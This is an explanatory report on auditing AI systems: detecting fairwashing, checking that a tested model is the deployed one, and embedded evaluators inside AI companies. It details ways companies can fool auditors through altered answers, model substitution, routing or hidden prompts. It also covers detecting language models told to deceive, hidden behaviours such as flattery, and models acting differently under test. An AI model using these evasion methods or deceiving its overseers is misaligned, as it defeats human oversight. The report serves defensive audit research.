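Setting the limit is also difficult. In the experiments, the limit was the error rate of the most accurate model the researchers could train for the task. A limit that strict could flag an honest company whose model was slightly worse than the best. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that an honest company always stays within the limit, but a real auditor would have to defend its choice of limit to a company accused of fraud.

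The method works only while the labels are secret, so an auditor who publishes the labelled cases to justify a verdict can't safely reuse them.

### Comparing the audit API with what users get

Decisions collected from the public service are better evidence of manipulation than recruiters' marks, because they show what this company's model actually answered rather than what a good model would probably answer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal procedure, the Two-Source Audit Model.

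The auditor sends most of its queries to the audit API and calculates the fairness measure as usual. It also collects some decisions from the public service, works out what the audit API should have reported for each, and counts the mismatches. The company fails one test if its answers are unfair and another if there are too many mismatches. Separate verdicts are useful because discrimination and concealing it call for different legal responses.

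Matching the API's data to the website's is the hard part. A discrepancy can come from an error rather than manipulation, as with TikTok's faulty view counts. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a single discrepancy is enough to show manipulation if an API should return exactly what the website shows, as Twitter's once did.

Other sources are harder to compare with the audit API. A hiring company's API might have a field for gender, while its public website accepts only a CV. The auditor has to guess the applicant's gender, for example from the last letter of the first name. The paper's rule treats names ending in a, e or i as female and most others as male, and decides names ending in h or y by coin toss. It was right for 94.2% of the French names in the simulation. In 127 comparisons, wrong guesses would produce about seven mismatches even if the company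 were honest. The auditor therefore sets the threshold for mismatches high enough that an honest company has a 5% chance of exceeding it.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the procedure on the census simulation described earlier, in which the company passes by changing about 32% of the women's negative answers. They report that an auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks caught the company 70% of the time. Using about 340 cross-checks raised detection to 100% but left fewer queries for estimating fairness, so that estimate was less precise. In a second simulation, which used the COMPAS reoffending dataset, the model was so biased that the company had to change a large share of its answers to pass. The auditor caught it almost every time, however the queries were divided.

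Detection also depended on how the company cheated. When it raised all the women's scores instead of changing individual answers, the auditor caught it 57% of the time. When it changed the answers only for women who had narrowly missed acceptance, detection fell to 37%. A competent company would probably choose those women, because accepting them looks most plausible, so 37% may be a better guide than 70%. It is unclear why detection fell, since this method needed almost as many changes as the original one. A fourth method, described as randomised, was detected 80% of the time, although it is defined in the same way as the method detected 70% of the time. The percentages are best treated as rough.

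A company could hide its changes by inflating the normal rate of mismatches. Suppose wrong guesses produce mismatches in 6% of cases, and the company's changes raise this to 20%. If the auditor accepts 20% as normal, it will accuse the company no more often than it would accuse an honest one, however many cases it checks. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the normal rate from outside sources such as censuses and surveys, which they compare to the rule that financial auditors must be independent of their clients.

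The procedure also depends on the company treating the auditor like any other user of the public service. Uber's fake cars show how this can fail. Auditors can make themselves harder to identify by changing network addresses and imitating ordinary behaviour, but they then risk the bans and legal threats described earlier.

### How much mismatch is normal for an AI model?

An AI company can offer the same model through an API and a chat app, and the two may behave differently even if the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They took questions from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and other behaviour, and sent the same questions through both the API and the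 chat app.

On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The API was also more consistent, with two attempts at the same question 2.1 points more likely to be both right or both wrong. For ChatGPT, moving from the API to the chat app made about as much difference as moving between successive model versions, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

The researchers tried to rule out innocent explanations for the gap between the app and the API. They opened a new browser session for each question, turned off memory and chat history, and submitted the question to both channels within seconds. They disabled web search where they could and otherwise told the model not to use it. They also tried to make the API behave like the app by adding the hidden instructions that companies are thought to place before a user's message, and by varying settings such as the amount of reasoning. None of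 this reliably closed the gap. They could not confirm that both channels ran exactly the same version of a model, and they don't attribute the gap to any single cause.

The gap is in the direction a company trying to impress evaluators would want. But this was the ordinary API that paying customers use, so the companies would have had to improve it for everyone. An auditor who treated a three-point difference as proof of fairwashing would probably accuse honest companies.

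This creates a problem for the Two-Source Audit Model. The company is best placed to explain a mismatch because it knows which instructions it adds, how it routes requests and which version is running, but the auditor can't simply accept its explanation. An auditor with a special evaluation channel can avoid part of the problem by comparing that channel with the ordinary paid API instead of the chat app, since the two should have more in common.

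The auditor should also test both channels at about the same time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, warns that companies often update models silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same. If the auditor tests one channel in March and the other in May, an update could look like manipulation. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to repeat each question several times on both channels to judge whether a mismatch is more than normal variation. Wang and colleagues asked every question five times.

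### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the company knows all the questions but not which answers the auditor will use. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, such as 2,000 job applications.
2. The company runs its model on all of them, stores the answers and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole set, so that it can't change an answer later without being caught.
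3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones it chose.

The last step uses a technique called private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a one in the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The company multiplies each stored answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, but it can't read the encrypted numbers or the results. Every product is zero except the one at the chosen position, so when the auditor decrypts the total, it gets the answer it wanted.

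The protocol is fast enough to use. Retrieving one item from a 128-mebibyte database took about 28 milliseconds, and a set of yes-or-no answers is far smaller. The company doesn't have to change its model, and the auditor still sees only 400 answers, so the protocol reveals no more about the model than an ordinary audit would.

Hiding the queries forces a company that wants to lie to alter answers across the whole set, which gives the auditor a better chance of catching an altered answer. Hiding them is not enough by itself, because the company can still alter its answers before storing them. The auditor also needs canary queries, whose true answers it already knows. It could get these by submitting a few applications through an ordinary customer's account. Godinot and colleagues also suggest asking crowd workers to label the canaries, but crowd workers can judge only which answer is right,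 not which answer this model gives its customers.

If the company has altered a given share of its answers, the chance that canaries expose it is:

**1 − (1 − effectiveness × share altered)^(number of canaries)**

A canary's effectiveness is the chance that the company fails to recognise it. With five canaries that are each 80% effective, a company has a 2% chance of being caught if it alters 0.5% of its answers, and a 37% chance if it alters 11%.

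In the earlier balanced audit of 400 applications, changing two answers was enough to hide an excess of one percentage point. When the auditor hides its choice of 400 among 2,000, the company can't be sure what gap the sample will show, so it needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues calculate a number of changes that is always enough:

**(excess gap + safety margin) × size of the smaller group in the full set**

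For a 95% chance of passing, the margin is √(2 ln 80 ÷ 200), or about 0.21, where 200 is the size of the smaller group in the sample. The company therefore changes about (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000 answers, or 220.

This comparison makes the protocol look stronger than it is. A margin of 0.21 means the gap must be 21 percentage points below the limit, which is possible only if the limit is above 21 points. The limit in the hiring audit is ten points, so the company could not get this guarantee even if it accepted men and women at identical rates.

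The formula is also cautious, because it gives a sufficient number of changes, not the minimum. If the model accepts about half of each group, the necessary margin is about seven points by a standard approximation, and about 84 changes are enough. A company willing to accept even odds of passing needs no margin, so it can change only ten answers, which brings the gap down to the limit.

| Audit | Company's chance of passing | Answers changed | Chance that five canaries catch it |
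|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Certain | 2 of 400 | 2% |
| Hidden queries, cautious formula | At least 95% | 220 of 2,000 | 37% |
| Hidden queries, approximation | About 95% | 84 of 2,000 | 16% |
| Hidden queries, no safety margin | About 50% | 10 of 2,000 | 2% |

Ten altered answers out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so the canaries are no more likely to catch this company than in an ordinary audit. But the company gains much less from cheating. In the ordinary audit, altering two answers turned a certain failure into a certain pass. In this one, an honest company with the same 11-point gap would pass roughly 40% of the time by luck, and altering ten answers raises that only to about 50%.

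Godinot and colleagues also calculated detection rates with 50 canaries for the real datasets described earlier, on which the company wants to hide half of its gap. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, hiding the queries raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. On the credit card records, with gender as the protected attribute, it rose from 20% to 36%. On the tweets labelled for hate speech, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the company needed few changes.

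These roughly doubled rates depend on Godinot and colleagues' assumption that the company would remove its entire gap from the stored answers, whereas in the ordinary audit it removed only half. They assumed this because, in all seven comparisons, the limit was too tight for the formula to guarantee the 80% chance of passing that the company was supposed to want. If the company removed half in both audits, it would alter about the same share of its answers and face about the same risk from the canaries, but it would have only about an even chance of passing.

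An auditor is more likely to detect altered answers if it uses more cases, draws equal numbers from each group and, above all, finds more canaries. Godinot and colleagues also suggest making the company answer for the smaller group first. Any later changes would then have to be in the larger group, where each one affects the gap between groups less. A stronger protocol would run the model on encrypted questions so the company never saw them, but this is currently slow and often requires changes to the model.

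The agreed cases also have to resemble the ones the system handles in real life, because the company could treat everyone outside the set differently. Verma and colleagues studied how an auditor's choice of cases limits what a company can change after an audit. The company could change less when the cases were near the model's line between acceptance and rejection than when they were random, especially if the model was a neural network. But a sample of borderline cases may misstate the true gap. When they required the sample to reflect that gap, the amount the company could change in the worst case grew again. To find borderline cases, the auditor also needs to know how confident the model was, not just whether it answered yes or no.

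### Looking inside the model

An auditor with grey-box or white-box access can check whether an answer fits the calculations that supposedly produced it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much this access helps compared with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

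In the first of three experiments, the simulated auditor estimated the fairness gap of small classifiers, which are models that give yes-or-no answers. In the second, it tried to detect when a developer had reported a false answer from a classifier. The third concerned lies told by language models, which is a different problem because the model itself is deceptive and the company may be honest. The table gives detection scores on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

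| Task | With answers only | With access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | Accurate, given enough queries and a large enough auditor | Error smaller by 1 to 3 percentage points |
| Detect a false answer from the developer | 0.50 | About 0.69 on average |
| Detect a language model's lie | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | 0.99 |

Access to the model's internals did little to improve the fairness estimates because the fairness gap depends only on the model's answers. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the simulated auditor was large enough to use them. If the company is honest, allowing many queries may therefore help a fairness auditor more than giving access to the model's internals.

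Of the tasks tested, detecting a false answer depended most on access to the model's internals. In this experiment, the developer ran its model on a different input from the one the auditor sent and reported that result. The researchers chose the substitute input so that the model's answer flipped but its confidence stayed about the same. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. This is consistent with the impossibility result for audits that rely on answers alone.

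Each further piece of access improved detection by a different amount. The model's raw score, the number it converts into a yes or no, added 0.08 to the average detection score. Neural networks process an input in layers. Access to the last layer before the answer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer helps because it is closest to the input and may keep traces of it that later layers lose. Increasing the number of queries beyond about 100 per model made little difference.

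A score of 0.69 is far from proof, and it depends on how carefully the developer chooses the substitute. A careless developer would be much easier to catch. When the researchers used the nearest input with the opposite answer, without matching the model's confidence, the raw score alone was enough to catch almost every false answer.

The experiment used small classifiers trained on synthetic data with only five input features, so the figures may not carry over to commercial models. The simulated auditor had also learned from labelled honest and false answers from about 1,050 other models, and someone investigating a single company is unlikely to have such data. Goyal and colleagues' main charts show the best of 64 runs at each setting, so a typical auditor would do somewhat worse.

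The lie detection experiment used much larger models, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters, and took their replies from an existing collection in which the models had sometimes been told to deceive the user. Access to the internal layer closest to the output alone provided most of the benefit, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers.

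The benefit shrank when the detectors were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies, which included a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. On one kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data could make this worse, probably because the detectors were learning features specific to one kind of lie.

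*AuditBench* (2026) is further evidence that access to a model's internals does not replace a good method. It tests whether an AI agent can find behaviours that researchers have hidden in language models, such as flattery or self-promotion. Tools that used the models' internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. The best tools that only sent questions and read the answers did better than the tools that used internals. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' result on false answers, because a hidden behaviour can show up in ordinary conversation, whereas a single altered yes or no looks the same as an honest one.

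The company also supplies the internals, so they could be false too. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking several layers of activity is harder than flipping an answer. That is true of the cheat they tested, in which the internals came from the right model but the wrong input. But a company could run a separate, compliant model for auditors and hand over that model's real internals. These would match the answers, and the auditor would still not know whether customers were using the same model.

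## How can an auditor know that the tested model is the deployed one?

Model substitution means serving a different model, or a changed version, under the same name. A company can do it during an audit or afterwards. This is easy because one product name covers several parts that the company can change separately.

### What can change under one name

Further training changes a model's weights. A developer can also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider might serve a smaller or compressed model to save money or cope with heavy demand.

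Most chatbots also receive hidden instructions from the company, known as a system prompt, before the user's message. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. By that account, the weights had not changed, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

Filters can block a request or a reply, and a router can choose which of several models answers. Suppose the hiring company has a main model with a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women, and a cheaper one with a gap of 25. If it sends a random 20% of applications to the cheaper model, the overall gap is 9 points, which is within the ten-point limit. On busy days it sends 40%, and the gap rises to 13. An audit on a quiet day would therefore pass a system that fails on busy days, even though neither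 model has changed.

Even the software that runs a finished model can affect its answers. In September 2025, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude's quality to three bugs in its serving systems. During the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to misconfigured servers. In a video for investors, transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it serves Claude on four families of chips, each with its own software. A fault in one of these setups could affect some customers but not an auditor.

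An audit's verdict applies to the weights, instructions, filters, routing and software that produced the answers. If a second team repeats the audit and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or the product changed, unless the company has kept the old version available.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 1,000 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the accuracy of the cheaper GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

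The clearest change in GPT-4 was that it had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and the details suggest that this, rather than weaker mathematical ability, lowered its score. The March version usually followed the instruction, writing 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four. Without the instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version called almost all of the numbers composite, and because half of them were prime, a program that always answered "composite" would score 50%.

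The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the first version of the paper because its primality test used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. They also objected to the coding test, which failed any answer that would not run exactly as written. The June version of the model had started putting formatting marks around its code, so correct programs could fail.

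These are good reasons to doubt that GPT-4 had become less capable, but an auditor's results from March would still not have described how it behaved in June. The size of the change also depends on what is measured. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 standard tests every day or month, and Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts it found were below 5%. The comparison of GPT-4 versions is not evidence of secret changes, since OpenAI had labelled both versions and offered them side by side.

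### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta advertised a second-place score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta wrote in a note in its announcement that the score came from an "experimental chat version", which was not the version it had released.

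LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The site changed its rules and added the public version, which ranked 32nd. A Meta spokeswoman said the company experiments with many custom variants, and this one was optimised for chat and also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed reports of uneven quality in the public model to services that were still adjusting their software to run it.

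Meta had disclosed that the ranked model was an experimental version, but anyone who saw only the ranking would have expected too much of the model they could download, even if every vote was genuine. Outsiders could check the difference between the two because Meta had published Maverick's weights. If the model had been closed, they could have tested only Meta's own service.

### Comparing outputs

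*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a cheap statistical test for whether a company's API serves the same model as a reference copy. The auditor sends the same prompts to both. Because even one model's replies to the same prompt vary, the test counts how often two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position.

Suppose two replies from the reference copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and two replies from the API match in 14. If one reply from each source matches in only 10, the distance between the sources is:

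**12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6**

If the two models were identical, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and counts how often the resulting distance is at least 6.

In simulations with ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected quantization and similar changes 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave different answers from Meta's published weights. If the false alarm rate were 5%, as in the simulations, only one or two of the 31 services would be expected to differ by chance.

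A difference in outputs doesn't reveal its cause, which could be quantization, a hidden watermark or a setting that the provider implemented wrongly. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that providers choose their own default system prompts, software and degree of randomness, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a service with a single reference copy can mistake these choices for substitution.

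*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how well one test could distinguish the tested model from the deployed one. The test flagged 78% of swaps to a different base model and only 8% of small changes in randomness. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between minimum and high reasoning effort, so a company that let its model think for longer could easily appear to have replaced the model.

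A dishonest provider can hide a substitution by mixing models. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, 20% of the replies came from a compressed model, and the statistical test did no better than chance at detecting the substitution. The provider could also send only well-known test questions to the real model. Asking the model for its name helps little, because a system prompt can often make it claim to be a different model.

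Resellers create a further risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, one service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those from the official versions. According to the paper, passing the test would not have certified the service, since the test covers only the sampled questions.

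An auditor of a closed model has no reference copy, but can still use the test to compare an evaluation channel with an ordinary paid account, and can repeat the comparison every week after the audit. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, a year of weekly tests would cost about $50. A match would be reassuring, but it could not prove which weights produced the answers.

### Version names and notice periods

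The simplest remedy is a name that always refers to the same version. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered dated version names through their APIs, alongside general names that were switched to newer versions. Auditors who use a dated name can state which version they tested, and a second team can request the same one until the developer retires it.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Google promised two weeks' notice before pointing one of its "latest" model names to a new version. Sixty days is enough to finish most tests, but academic papers often take longer to appear, and by then outsiders may be unable to repeat the work. In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so a retired model could be re-examined later if Anthropic agrees.

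A version name shows only which model the company says it is running. It also doesn't normally cover the instructions and filters in a consumer app, which the company can change at different times from the model.

### Fingerprints and trusted hardware

A cryptographic commitment makes it easier to check a company's claim that the tested model is the deployed one. Before the audit, the company publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if any of the weights changed. If a court or regulator later obtains the deployed weights, it can compare their fingerprint with the published one. But an auditor can't tell from the fingerprint alone which model answered a particular request, since the company could publish one model's fingerprint and run another.

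Trusted hardware can link the published fingerprint to the model loaded on a running machine. Some recent chips have an area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't easily read or alter. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software and model it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one.

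This check slows the model down very little when it handles many requests at once. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With it, the model produced 3% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at once and 15% fewer when handling a single request.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting hosted by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, lists two other weaknesses. The chips have limited protection against skilled physical attacks, which matters because the audited company may keep the chips in its own building. Current versions are also generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

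*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the method depends on particular Nvidia-style chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic serves Claude on both, so an auditor using this method could check only part of Claude's traffic. Unless the auditor can also inspect the software that the chip has fingerprinted, the signature proves only that an unknown program is running.

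### Proving a single reply

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a company did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. For a language model, it works roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. It answers a request and produces a proof that those weights turn this prompt into this reply.
3. Anyone who has the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check that they fit together, without seeing the weights.

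Until recently, producing such a proof took many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare released a much faster prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a defence against routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with replies. The published tests used Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard dispute, rather than Claude.

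*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve has an average overhead of about 72 times per chip, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that covers more of each reply but does not keep the weights secret.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | About 400 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
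| Overhead | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 110 to 500 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |

The overheads are not directly comparable because each team measured against different software. Song points out that FlashProve's figure compares the proving time with the time the model takes to read a text. Writing is slower than reading, so the overhead for a complete reply could be lower.

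FlashProve is already fast enough for a small audit. If each of the 400 job applications filled the 1,024-token limit, one H100 chip could prove all the answers in about an hour, at 110 tokens per second. The proofs would take up 7.5 GB, and checking them one after another would take just under two hours. Proving every reply to customers would be far too expensive, but proving one in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% to computing costs, or less if Song's point about writing applies.

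Solberg explains that, by default, FlashProve proves only the model's top choice for the next token. That could be enough for a hiring model that answers with a single word, but not for an audit of a chatbot's advice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check whether the company made the model's random choices fairly, and the proof still passes if the company cuts a reply short. Solberg has an interest in pointing out a competitor's limits, but others can check these specific claims against the design.

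Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, but each one reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve and Sable also change the model. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems use versions of the model that calculate in whole numbers. Commercial models calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can vary slightly with the chip or the order in which it adds numbers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly.

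Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number version and the standard model have different top choices at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, even at the lower rate a 100-token reply from the standard model would match FlashProve's version at every position less than once in 1,000 attempts. The company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or accept a looser check. For Sable, the difference was 13.7% on one model, although its versions of two others scored within 2 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

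Song, an independent researcher, proposes leaving the commercial model unchanged and proving that a random sample of its calculations is correct to within a rounding tolerance. At the default setting, a company could skip almost half of the calculations, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Reducing that share to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proofs. The system is also at an early stage, and proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

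Errors in the software could undermine any of these proofs. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that the method is sound. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

### The same model with different instructions

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a valid proof certifies only the relationship its designers encoded. If that relationship is "these weights turned this input into this output", the company can still treat auditors and customers differently.

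In the hiring audit, the company could add a hidden instruction to the auditor's requests to give women the benefit of the doubt. It would still use the same weights for everyone, and every proof would be valid. Or it could filter only customers' requests, rejecting applicants with a two-year gap in employment before their applications reach the model. This filter would probably reject more women than men, and no proof about the model could reveal it.

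| What the company changes | Comparing outputs | Proof about the weights | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses another model for everyone | Usually detects it, given a reference copy | Detects it | Detects it |
| Compresses the model | Sometimes detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Adds hidden instructions | May detect a difference, but not its cause | Detects it only if the proof covers the instructions | Detects it only if the fingerprint covers the instructions |
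| Adds a filter outside the model | Detects it only if the test prompts trigger the filter | Does not detect it | Detects it only if the filter runs in the protected area |
| Gives auditors a better version | Detects it only with samples from ordinary accounts | Detects it only if users' replies have proofs too | Detects it only if the auditor can check users' servers too |

Song's system deals with part of this problem by requiring the company to commit to its hidden prompts and reasoning settings as well as its weights. If auditors and customers check their replies against the same commitment, the company can't secretly use different prompts for the two groups. The system doesn't currently cover external filters, although the company could commit separately to a filter that is itself a model.

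Proofs for the auditor's own requests show only which model answered the auditor. To check which model answers customers, the auditor needs proofs for a random sample of customer requests, and the company must lock its records before it learns which requests the auditor will pick. If the company used the wrong model for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. FlashProve could generate proofs for 300 short requests in less than an hour.

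*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar method that doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. Devices on the data centre's network would record its traffic. Isolated computers would then rerun a random sample to check that the company used only approved models and surrounding software. The sample would contain customers' private messages, so the auditor should see only the result of the check. The records would also have to be complete, because a company could otherwise leave out requests it had sent to another model. Checking for missing traffic would require equipment inside the company's data centres.

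## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access comparable to an employee's, but belongs to another organisation. Unlike customers, embedded evaluators can study unreleased models, read training records, and question the people who trained the models. But the company chooses the evaluators, knows what they ask for, and can usually remove information from their report before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI both began formal programmes of this kind in autumn 2026. Two investigations from that year, one at each company, show how much depends on the terms of the arrangement.

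### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Casper and colleagues objected to black-box audits in 2024 because such audits limit how much of a model auditors can see. By 2026 the argument also covered when evaluators arrive and what they examine besides the model. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that a company was about to release.

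Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, raises three objections in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model may do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in concluding that such evaluators are necessary. But the breach of Hugging Face, described below, supports its case, because the problem arose well before the final checkpoint.

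The older kind of evaluation relied heavily on what the company chose to disclose. For example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did a preliminary check of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests during ten business days of API access. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

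*Expanding external access to frontier AI models for dangerous capability evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) helps to describe what embedding adds by separating what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells them and how much time they have. Its three access levels run from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. In practice, access to the model and access to information don't always increase together. In both of the 2026 investigations, the evaluators read confidential records but could not query the most important models.

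Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could rule out deception. An audit with white-box access can still rank low on this scale if company staff supply all the records.

Embedded evaluators give up non-detectability completely, since the company knows who they are and whom they have interviewed. In return, they gain access to records that the company made for its own use. If engineers use a benchmark score to plan the next training run, falsifying it would mislead the engineers too. A summary written for evaluators has no such safeguard, so it matters whether they get the internal records or only a summary.

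### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the subject on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same day to give evaluators employee-level access. Companies also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

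Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions: independent evaluators with full editorial control, several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same level of access as a highly privileged employee. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also people who run or work for evaluation groups, who would benefit from these conditions.

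Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

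On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI with those the letter asks for.

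| Term | The September letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Several organisations that the company does not own, govern or do other significant business with | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI selected Apollo as one of four |
| Scope | Models, serious incidents, and practices from training to safeguards | Risk assessments | Four claims about whether models subvert control |
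| Tools and data | The same as senior staff who do comparable work | Close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Payment and resources | No reward that depends on the findings | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Redaction | Only for interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, within a time limit | "Narrow" in the October announcement, any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
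| End of access | No retaliation for unflattering results | Anthropic could decline individual requests in the November assessment | The pilot lasts four months |

OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication, according to its paper *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A delay can be harmless if it gives the company time to fix a security hole that the report would reveal. It is more serious if the report concerns a model already in use.

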